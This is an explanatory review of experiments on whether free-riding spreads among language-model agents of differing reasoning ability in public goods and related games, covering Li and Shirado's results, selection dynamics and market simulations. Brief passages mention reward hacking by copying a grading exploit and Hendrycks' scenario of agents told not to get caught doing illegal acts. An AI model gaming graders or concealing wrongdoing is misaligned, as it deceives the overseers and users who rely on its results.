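# How self-interested strategies spread among AI agents that differ in reasoning ability

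## Social dilemmas, reasoning models and three ways a strategy can spread

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that makes decisions and takes actions for a person or a firm. Agents increasingly share computing capacity, bargain over prices and divide up work with one another. Some reason at much greater length than others before they act, and experiments since 2025 suggest that these agents often take more from shared resources and contribute less. The question is whether this behavior spreads to other agents, and if so, how.

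Four agents start with 100 points each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put its points into a common pool or keep them. The organiser doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, including those who contributed nothing. If all four give, the pool grows from 400 to 800 and each agent ends with 200. If one keeps its points, the pool grows from 300 to 600, every agent receives 150, and the one that kept its points ends with 250.

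| Agents that give | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

This is a public goods game, and Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put it to language models in exactly this form. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the general payoff of agent i as

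π_i = (e − c_i) + α · (c_1 + … + c_N) / N

where e is what each agent starts with, c_i is what agent i contributes, N is the number of agents and α is the factor that multiplies the pool. A contributed point returns only α/N points to its giver, which in the example is half a point. So giving 100 points costs the giver 50 on balance, whatever the others do, and brings each of the other three 50. As long as α lies between 1 and N, the group gains from every contribution and the contributor loses by it.

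### Dominance, equilibrium and repetition

Such a situation is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. Free-riding means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Keeping the points is a dominant action, meaning that it earns an agent more than any alternative no matter what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is not an equilibrium for all four agents to give, since any one of them could move from 200 points to 250 by keeping its points. It is an equilibrium for nobody to give, because a lone giver would fall from 100 to 50. This is the only equilibrium of the single-round game, and it leaves each agent with half of what it would have if all four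 gave.

The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 each for two cooperators and 1 each for two defectors. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so defection is dominant here too.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, provided that the players don't know when it will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they also defect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that each round leads to another with probability δ, and that both agents cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round.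 Continued cooperation gives each agent an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. In their main experiments, Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives an expected total of 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents but does not guarantee it. The threat to stop giving is also less targeted in a group of four, because an agent that stops giving to punish one free-rider also takes 50 points from each of the other givers.

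Experimenters do not always tell a model clearly which of these games it is playing. Li and Shirado's prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain" even in games that last one round, so a model that gives under that prompt hasn't necessarily misread the payoffs.

### What "reasoning better" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Their developers trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Li and Shirado count GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as a non-reasoning model, although it can also write out steps when prompted to.

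Agents can differ in reasoning ability in several other ways, and the experiments vary different ones, which affects how to read their results. The models in *CoopEval* differ in size, and include a small, cheap version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the much more capable GPT-5.2. Li and Shirado compare two models that differ in training, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Because these were trained separately, Li and Shirado have to assume that the two share most of their foundations. Their comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "extended thinking" mode off and on is cleaner, since only the mode changes.

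Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a user requests from a reasoning model, is a separate variable from whether a model is a reasoning model, and the two may not affect cooperation in the same direction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens a round and an option to join an institution whose members could reward and punish each other. The four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed more as effort increased, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At high effort, about two thirds of its play was high contribution (15 tokens or more) and about 30% was free-riding (5 or fewer).

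Reasoning depth is how many steps of "what will the others do, given what they expect of me" an agent works through. The traveler's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues also gave to their models, isolates it fairly well. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they agree, both earn that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Against a partner who names 5, naming 4 earns 6 instead of 5, and naming 4 never does worse than naming 5. If neither seller will name 5, the same argument rules out 4 and then 3, until both name 2 and earn 2 each. Each step requires a further assumption about what the other seller has already worked out.

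The single-round public goods game requires no such depth, because simple arithmetic shows that keeping the points is best for an agent whatever the others think. Agents that give less in this game may be better at arithmetic or put more weight on their own score, but the drop in giving is poor evidence that they think further ahead. In the repeated game, an agent that thinks further ahead might even give more, because it can foresee that it will lose the others' contributions if it free-rides.

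### Response, copying and selection

Suppose the four agents play many rounds, one of them free-rides from the start, and eventually most of them do. Three different processes could explain this.

Response occurs when cooperators cut their own cooperation because others in their group free-ride. For example, a giver may notice that it earns 150 but would earn 200 in a group of givers, and stop giving because a partner does not give. Response is usually based on conditional cooperation, which means cooperating to the extent that others do. The agent has not been converted to free-riding, so it will give again if it is placed among givers. GPT-4o's giving declined when Li and Shirado grouped it with o1, which looks like a case of response.

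Or the giver may have noticed that its partner earned 250 and copied the partner's method. A strategy spreads by copying when an agent adopts a way of acting that it has seen another agent use. A copier would go on free-riding in a new group where everyone else gives. Agents can copy successful strategies or common ones. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), a simulation without language models, gives each simulated agent both tendencies and represents them separately in its equations. Copying can also spread something that the copier would not have found alone, such as a trick for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

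Under selection, higher-scoring strategies become more common because users, developers or markets pick them, even if no agent changes its strategy. For example, a firm that runs agents from two vendors sees the free-riders score 250 points and the givers 150, cancels its subscription to the givers, and is left with only free-riders. Tewolde and colleagues model users moving to better-performing models with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows when it scores above the average. Which strategy spreads depends on whether the firm compares individual agents or whole teams. Within any mixed group in the table, a free-rider scores 100 points more than a giver. But a group of four givers scores 200 each and a group of four free-riders 100 each, so a firm that compared whole teams would keep the givers.

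Cooperators can also lose money and keep cooperating, which is easily mistaken for one of these three kinds of spread. In the example, when one agent starts to free-ride, the group total falls from 800 to 700 and each giver loses 50 points, even though the strategy has not spread. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) documented this with five production models. In its game, six players hold 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, there is a known probability that everyone loses their savings. Groups made up entirely of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one Gemini agent was replaced by Qwen3-235B, which usually pays its share for nine rounds and skips the tenth, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents hardly changed their behavior. Across the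 mixed groups, when one more round of fair shares was needed at the end, they failed to pay in 0.1% of cases.

The same experiment includes harsher partners, scripted never to contribute. Three of the five models nearly stopped contributing once the target was out of reach, but Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20 contributed another 12.1 and 11.1 units per game, on average, after that point.

### What would count as evidence

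To show response, an experimenter needs each agent's choices round by round and a comparison with the same agents in groups without free-riders. A fall in contributions is not enough, since agents also cut back for other reasons. In the mixed groups of Huynh and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, contributed only 10.5 units, when an equal split would have been 20, alongside five Grok agents that contributed far more than their share. Luna was exploiting generous partners, which is nearly the opposite of withdrawing from selfish ones.

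Findings about response in humans can't be assumed to hold for AI agents either. In human groups, contributions to public goods usually decline over the rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that first-round contributions came close to human levels in eight of eleven models, but the usual decline did not follow. Group totals can also be misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents reproduced the overall course of human cooperation, although individual agents followed different rules from people.

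Copying calls for control over what an agent sees. One would show some agents a profitable free-rider and others not, then move all of them to fresh groups and watch whether the habit travels. Behaviour within the original group can't settle it. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, make the point about cooperation, which may rest on shared expectations, on incentives or on plain imitation and look the same from outside. They therefore removed mechanisms from their simulated societies one at a time, and asked each agent privately what it thought others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute. The asking was not neutral. When the answers became part of what agents read in later rounds, contributions rose in all four model families, by between 0.6 and 1.4 points out of 10. (What they call "social selection" is the agents' choice of partners and exclusion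 of poor contributors, a different thing from selection by users or markets.)

To study selection, a researcher keeps each agent's behavior fixed, measures what it earns in every mixture of types, and then calculates or observes how each type's share of the population changes. Huynh and colleagues calculated this for their five models. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least relative to its groupmates came to predominate. In a population of 30, mixed at random into groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share, prevailed at moderate and high risk. Their formula describes agents copying one another, but each "strategy" is an entire model, so the real-world equivalent is a user replacing one model with another. Direct evidence would have to come from records of such replacements.

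### Four views

One view, based mainly on experiments by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, is that reasoning itself makes models selfish and that cooperative partners then become selfish too, mainly in response to them. Another view is that selfish strategies spread by selection, largely regardless of whether partners change their behavior, because free-riders earn more than the partners they exploit.

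Those who stress the rules of interaction reply that payoffs depend on those rules. If agents meet again or can sign binding contracts, cooperation can become the self-interested choice, and Tewolde and colleagues found that selection under such rules raised cooperation. The remaining view gives more weight to training and instructions than to reasoning. In *CoopEval*, the recent models defected in single-round games whether or not they reasoned first, though each was instructed to maximise its own points. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, telling Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own payoff mattered cut its average contribution from 18 units to 0.3 when there was no risk to avert.

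These views differ on questions that experiments can address. One is whether longer reasoning lowers cooperation when everything else about the model stays the same. Others are whether cooperative agents reduce their cooperation when they are grouped with free-riders, and whether agents copy rule-breaking that they see others benefit from. The views also differ on whether exploiters keep their advantage once the agents they exploit have changed or disappeared, and on whether results from games with a few players and short rules hold for systems that people use.

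## The view that reasoning makes models selfish and that others follow

On this view, a model that reasons before it acts works out that giving would lower its score, so it keeps its points. Its more generous partners then find that they are supporting a model that doesn't give, and they stop giving too. Either claim could be true without the other, since a model might turn selfish without changing its partners' behavior. Li and Shirado tested both, and their paper is the best case for the view. Their evidence on spread concerns how partners respond to selfish models.

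The wording of the prompts strengthens the argument, because a model that kept its points was not following an instruction to maximise them. The general instruction was only to read the rules of a study carefully and answer the question, and the rules then listed the options.

### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in the single-round version of the four-player game, running each condition 100 times. When GPT-4o answered straight away, it cooperated by giving its points in 96% of trials. They then used chain-of-thought prompting, which required the model to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Cooperation fell by roughly 60% with five or six steps and stood at 33% with 15, so the extra nine or ten steps made little difference. The result is stronger evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation than that longer reasoning reduces it further.

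In one of the five-step trials, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of giving and of keeping, and compared them. Its last step was to allow for uncertainty and maximise self-interest. The prompt hadn't set that goal, so the model supplied it while reasoning. The view predicts this, though one trace can't establish that the step caused the choice.

They also tried what they call reflection, in which GPT-4o answered once, then saw its answer again and was asked to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%, to about 41%. A sceptic could object that asking a model to think again implies its first answer was wrong, and because that answer was nearly always to give, almost any change would reduce cooperation. This objection doesn't apply to the chain-of-thought trials, where GPT-4o had no earlier answer to revise.

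### Ten models in five families

Li and Shirado then compared models that reason before answering with closely related models that do not, using three cooperation games. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. The public goods game was the same as before. Each model played each game 100 times.

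| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game: average gift out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative choices out of 100 | Public goods game: cooperative choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
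| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning version gave less in all 15 comparisons, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold. The exception was DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found the same contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models in their longer game. For models of that period, these results support the claim that reasoning makes models more selfish, at least in direction.

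In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 was smaller than the gap between two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 trials, 92 more than GPT-4o. Yet it gave away nearly half of its points in the dictator game, so it wasn't indifferent to its partner. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado guessed that DeepSeek's developers had used different training data or put less weight on prosocial values.

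Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the opposite exception, since it still cooperated in more than 90% of trials in both games with extended thinking. The comparisons within Claude and within Qwen3-30B are the cleanest in the table because only the thinking mode changed. In the public goods game, thinking reduced Claude's cooperative choices from 99 to 93 and Qwen's from 64 to zero. Something other than the reasoning must explain most of the difference between those two drops.

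The fixed order of the options is another weakness, which Li and Shirado list among their limitations. Option A was the cooperative choice in every game with two options, so a model that habitually picked the first option would look generous, and it would look greedy if reasoning broke the habit. This habit can't explain all the results, because giving also fell in the dictator game, where models name a number instead of choosing from a list of options.

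### Punishment of free-riders

People often punish those who do not contribute, even at a loss to themselves, and this can keep a group cooperating. Li and Shirado therefore also tested whether reasoning models punish less. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model some of 100 points, and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. If the offer is below that minimum, both get nothing, so a model that sets a high minimum is willing to lose points to deny them to an unfair partner. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model has only watched one participant take points from another, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from the one who took them.

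| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | Second-party: punishments out of 100 | Third-party: punishments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
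| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

The reasoning versions in all five families punished less in the second-party punishment game. In the other two games, those from OpenAI, Google and Qwen punished less, though the ultimatum differences for OpenAI and Google could be chance, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more. Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, but these results don't support so broad a claim. In the body of the paper, they suggest more cautiously that the effect depends on the model.

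If the result for o1 carried over to groups, o1 would hurt its group both by contributing little and by leaving other free-riders unpunished. Li and Shirado did not test this combination. Their group experiment had no punishment option, so the only way an agent could respond to free-riders was to stop giving.

### Mixed groups over ten rounds

For the group experiment, Li and Shirado formed groups of four in all five possible combinations, from four GPT-4o agents to four o1 agents. Each group played the public goods game for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. Every agent received 100 new points each round and could read the whole history of choices and earnings. The prompts did not include the number of rounds, so no agent could reason backwards from a known last round.

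Groups of four GPT-4o agents ended with an average total of 3932 points, and groups of four o1 agents with 740. Li and Shirado do not define these totals exactly, but they appear to be the group's combined gain over its starting points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and four agents can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the maximum gain is 4000. If so, the GPT-4o groups made about 39 of the 40 contributions on average, and the o1 groups made between seven and eight.

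Total earnings fell with every o1 agent that replaced a GPT-4o agent, but they would have fallen even if no agent had influenced another. In each round, an agent gained 50 points for every other agent that gave, and lost 50 if it gave. At the start, GPT-4o gave about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. If both had kept to those rates, the average gains per round would have been as follows.

| GPT-4o agents | o1 agents | Gain of each GPT-4o | Gain of each o1 | Gain of the group |
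|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 95 | – | 380 |
| 3 | 1 | 57.5 | 132.5 | 305 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 95 | 230 |
| 1 | 3 | −17.5 | 57.5 | 155 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each replacement lowers the group's total by 75 points a round, or 750 over ten rounds, even though no agent in this calculation changes its behavior. Falling group totals are therefore weak evidence that other agents follow the selfish ones.

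The round-by-round choices are better evidence. In mixed groups, GPT-4o started at its usual high rate of giving and then gave less and less, with a steeper decline in groups that had more o1 agents. In groups of four GPT-4o agents, giving stayed high throughout. This rules out repetition of the game alone as the cause of the decline, so something about playing with o1 lowered GPT-4o's giving.

GPT-4o also influenced o1, whose giving rose modestly when the two played together. Li and Shirado compare this rise to a bandwagon effect among people. Groups with two agents of each kind started at a combined rate of 57.5% and settled below 50%. Since o1's rate had risen from about 20%, GPT-4o's must have dropped below 80%. If o1 had climbed to 30%, GPT-4o's rate would have been under 70%. GPT-4o's giving therefore fell by more than o1's rose, but the mixed groups still ended far above the 20% of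 an all-o1 group.

This behavior fits conditional cooperation, and the most natural reading is that GPT-4o was responding to its partners rather than copying them. Li and Shirado did not move any agents to new groups, so the experiment can't rule out copying. But GPT-4o saw its partners' choices and not their reasoning, so it can't have picked up o1's way of thinking about the game.

### Who earned more

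A free-rider earns 100 points more than a giver in the same group, so o1's average lead over GPT-4o in a round is 100 points times the difference between their rates of giving. The lead starts at 75 points and shrinks towards zero as the two rates converge.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado wrote without qualification that o1 earns more than GPT-4o within mixed groups. In the conference version, they write that it tends to earn more "at least in early rounds". The qualification matters because o1's advantage depends on having generous partners, and its own conduct leaves fewer of them as the rounds go on.

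Compared with the members of a fully cooperative group, o1 does worse still, coming out ahead only when it is the sole free-rider and only until its partners cut back on giving. At the starting rates, a lone o1 agent among three GPT-4o agents gains 132.5 points a round, while an agent in an all-GPT-4o group gains 95. If the o1 agent keeps giving 20% of the time, it loses that advantage once its partners give less than about 70% of the time. In a group with two o1 agents, each gains no more than 95 even in the first round.

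### The claim of an 81% loss

In *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Petrova (2025) described the selfish behavior in the group experiment as infectious. She quoted Li as saying that it "became contagious" and lowered cooperative models' collective performance by 81%.

The 81% figure matches the difference between the all-o1 and all-GPT-4o groups, since 740 is 81% less than 3932. Because neither group mixed the two models, the figure measures how differently they behave when grouped only with copies of themselves, not how o1 affects a more cooperative model. The single-round results alone would predict nearly the same figure, because 20 cooperative choices is 79% less than 96.

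The difference also depends on what one counts. The totals seem to be gains over the starting points. If so, adding back the 4000 points each group received over ten rounds gives 7932 and 4740, and the second is 40% lower.

To measure contagion, we would compare GPT-4o's late-round giving in mixed groups with its giving among other GPT-4o agents. Li and Shirado plot these rates but give no summary figure for the difference. Their statement about the groups with two agents of each model implies a drop of at least 15 percentage points. That is enough to support the claim that o1's presence lowers GPT-4o's cooperation, though it is much smaller than the 81% figure.

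Petrova adds that even one selfish model lowered total payoffs for everyone involved. This is true of the group total and the GPT-4o agents, but in the opening rounds the selfish model gains more than it would have by cooperating.

### The human experiment behind the title

Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012). In ten studies with economic games, Rand and his colleagues found that people who decided more quickly cooperated more. In one design, participants in an anonymous four-person game gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They concluded that people are intuitively cooperative and that reflection favors self-interest. The parallel with language models is appealing, particularly because o1 took an average of 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took less than two.

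Attempts to repeat the time-pressure result have had mixed success, according to the *Registered Replication Report* (2017), which combined 21 replications with methods fixed in advance. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the difference in contributions was 15.31 percentage points in the original experiment and 10.37 points in the *Registered Replication Report*. But many participants had not obeyed the limits, and Medical Xpress (2017) reported that time pressure had little or no effect once the analysis included them.

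Excluding participants who miss a deadline can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%, and that a time limit doesn't change how much anyone gives. Under time pressure, the slow deciders miss the deadline. If the researcher drops them, the remaining average is 70%. In the delay condition, everybody can comply, so the average is 60%. The researcher finds a ten-point difference, but it comes entirely from the exclusions. The pooled results were consistent with this kind of bias and with no causal effect of time pressure.

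Li and Shirado acknowledge that the human findings are mixed and cite two of the earlier null results, though not the 2017 replication. They attribute the disagreement partly to limited control in the human experiments. Control is easier with language models, but their chain-of-thought experiment has a slight version of the same problem. When GPT-4o produced the wrong number of reasoning steps, they discarded the answer and asked again. This happened only occasionally, and it's hard to see how it could have caused the fall from 96% to 33%.

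The weakness of the human result therefore does little to undermine the findings about models, which come from separate trials. But it removes a reason to expect those findings to hold more widely. If reflection reliably made people selfish, one might suspect a general fact about reasoning in social dilemmas that would also apply to future models. Without that evidence, the explanation has to come from how developers build these particular systems.

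### Why reasoning might reduce giving

Li and Shirado offered an explanation of this kind in the earlier version of their paper. Developers train language models with human feedback that rewards helpful and considerate answers, so a quick answer tends to be generous. But the techniques behind reasoning models come partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. In the conference version, Li and Shirado add that many of the benchmarks used to train and evaluate reasoning models resemble contests, such as board games and exams. A model developed this way may also treat a shared pool as a contest.

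They present this as a possibility, and none of their three experiments tests it. Exams are also a doubtful example, because one candidate's correct answer takes nothing away from another's. A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes the game's arithmetic explicit and the model then acts on it. That would fit the GPT-4o trace, but it doesn't explain why Claude kept cooperating, since Claude presumably did the same arithmetic.

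Li and Shirado also point out that more reasoning could have made models more cooperative, by leading them past the immediate profit in free-riding to the conclusion that everyone does better by giving. The all-o1 groups are the best evidence that this did not happen. Their members had ten rounds of history, with poor results in nearly all of it, yet their cooperation stayed near 20%. Still, o1 gave somewhat more in generous groups, and in preliminary tests it also gave more when the stakes were larger.

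Selfish strategies might also spread through human users. Li and Shirado worry that people who consult reasoning models will mistake selfish advice for wise advice and use it to justify refusing to cooperate. This would be closer to copying than to responding, since the person would adopt the model's strategy rather than react to a loss. Li and Shirado cite research suggesting that people place more trust in systems that appear to reason well, but they ran no experiment with human participants.

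### The age of the models

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and the other eight models come from the same early period of reasoning systems. Their age matters more here than it would in a study of arithmetic or coding, where newer models would probably do the same things better. Li and Shirado's results depend on a contrast between a generous model that answers at once and a selfish one that reasons first, and developers can remove that contrast by changing either model. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested were told to maximise their own points, and they defected in single-round games even without reasoning. If a model already defects without reasoning, reasoning cannot make it much less cooperative, and a group of such models has no generous member for a free-rider to discourage.

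## The view that selection spreads selfish strategies

The selection view requires only that free-riders earn more than the agents that support them and gain users as a result. No agent has to change its behavior, so it matters little whether GPT-4o stops giving when it plays with o1. If it stops, the group has one fewer giver, and if it keeps giving, it earns less and loses users.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made an early case that selection spreads selfish strategies among AI agents. By "selfish" Hendrycks means having little regard for human interests, which is broader than free-riding among agents. Suppose one firm tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have all the same options, plus any illegal acts that would go unnoticed, so Hendrycks expects them to do better and firms with less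 successful agents to copy their design. He argues that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because others would build less altruistic ones and outcompete them. He accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it did in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a case.

Using the extra options helps an agent only if it is still better off after everyone else has reacted. Users may drop an agent that broke the law in their name, and partners may stop dealing with it. So the argument depends on payoffs, which Hendrycks describes in general terms and later researchers have modeled using games.

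### Selection among agents that cannot adapt

A market can change the behavior of a population of agents even when no agent knows what the market rewards. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, so this part of the argument no longer rests on analogy with biology. In their experiment, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and received no feedback.

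One market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word). At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 units a round and could survive about five rounds. By the last round, accuracy in the first market had risen to 94%. In the second, token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy, which that market neither rewarded nor punished, had fallen to 10%. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, which could have been due to chance or a tendency of the rewording, but both markets' final results still differed significantly from the control's.

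This experiment did not include a social dilemma, but it bears on the selection view because of how accuracy collapsed. Short answers were more often wrong, so a market that paid for short answers also got more wrong ones. If selfish conduct goes together with something users pay for, such as a high score on their own tasks, users could spread it without wanting it.

### How a strategy's share grows

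The replicator equation is the standard description of this process. If x_i is the share of users whose agents follow strategy i, and f_i is what that strategy earns on average, then

dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − f̄), where f̄ = x_1·f_1 + … + x_m·f_m

A strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its current share and to how far its earnings exceed the average over all users. With only free-riders and givers, and x for the share of free-riders, this becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x) times the amount by which free-riders out-earn givers. The level of earnings does not enter the equation, so free-riding spreads as long as free-riders out-earn givers, even if everyone is getting poorer as it spreads.

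The equation treats the population as infinitely large and the change as smooth. Simulations with a limited number of users often use the Fermi rule instead. User i looks at one other user, j, and adopts j's strategy with probability

p(i → j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (π_j − π_i)))

where π_i and π_j are the two users' payoffs and β is the selection strength. If β is zero, the user switches half of the time whatever the payoffs. If β is very large, the user almost always switches to a better-paid strategy and almost never to a worse-paid one.

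With β at 1, a user looking at someone who earns 0.2 more switches with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55. A user looking at someone who earns 0.2 less switches with probability 0.45. Suppose half of 512 users have free-riding agents, which earn 0.2 more than the other half's giving agents. If each user looks at one other user, about 128 users of givers will look at a free-rider, and about 70 of them will switch. About 128 users of free-riders will look at a giver, and about 58 of them will switch. Free-riding therefore gains about 13 users, or 2.5% of the population, in one step. For small payoff gaps, strategies spread on average as they do under the replicator equation, but at β/2 times the speed.

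When the imitators are users swapping one agent for another, as here, the Fermi rule describes selection and not copying.

### Group size and the gain from free-riding

In a public goods game with n players and multiplier k, a player who gives one unit gets back k/n, so a player gains 1 − k/n by keeping the unit instead. With k = 2, that gain is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. If users' agents meet in random groups, free-riders and givers can expect equally generous partners, so this gain is also the average payoff gap between them.

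Givers can come out ahead if they meet one another more often than chance would allow. Suppose that each partner is certain to be of the agent's own type with probability r, and is otherwise drawn at random from a population in which a share x gives. A giver's partners then give with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a free-rider's partners with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r. The giver has n − 1 partners, and each extra gift among them is worth k/n, so the giver gains r(n − 1)k/n from better company and loses 1 − k/n by giving. Giving pays on balance if

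r > (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

For k = 2, this threshold for r is 0.33 in groups of 4 and 0.49 in groups of 64. When groups form at random, r is zero, so selection favors free-riding at both sizes, and more strongly in groups of 64.

Much of the difference between the two sizes comes from holding k fixed. With a multiplier of 2, a gift creates the same total benefit however many agents share it, as with a fixed quantity of computing time. But a bug fix in shared software is worth as much to each user when there are 64 as when there are 4, so k grows with n. If k/n stays at one half, free-riding gains 0.5 at either size, and the threshold for r becomes 1/(n − 1), which falls from 0.33 with 4 agents to below 0.02 with 64. In the larger group, a slight tendency of givers to find one another would then be enough to protect them.

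These results hold only for agents that always give or always keep. An agent that watches the others can decide whether to give based on what they do, and language models asked for a strategy usually propose a conditional one like this.

### Five hundred simulated users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether users would select selfish agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies under two kinds of prompt. "Collective" prompts asked for a strategy that was collective, altruistic, benevolent or prosocial, and "Selfish" prompts asked for one that was selfish, individualistic, opportunistic or self-interested. The models then turned their strategies into Python code, which played the games. This made groups of 64 feasible, since no model had to answer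 in every round.

In all the games, players choose between cooperating and defecting over repeated rounds. The first is the public goods game with k = 2. In the second, the collective risk dilemma, every player receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and a player that does not contribute also keeps 1. A player gains by contributing when its contribution is the last one needed, so this game is not quite a social dilemma. A player is in that position less often in large groups. If everyone contributes half of the time, the probability is about 0.38 in a group of 4 and 0.10 in a group of 64.

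In the third game, players share a common pool resource, such as a fishery. Each player takes either a moderate or a double share of the stock, and the remaining stock then regrows. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone takes the moderate share, but is gone after the first round if everyone takes double. If only one player takes double, the next round's stock is at 84% of its full size in a group of 4 and 99% in a group of 64. The extra catch is the same in both cases, but the others in the large group can hardly notice the damage.

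The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and a prompt, and the models and prompts were equally represented at the start. In each generation, every user's agent played four games. The user then compared payoffs with one other user and switched according to the Fermi rule with β at 1. A user who switched received a new strategy written by the new model under the new prompt. Random changes to the model and the prompt, at a rate of 0.25% each, kept every combination available. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game, with 2000 generations per run, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

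| Game | Users with Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

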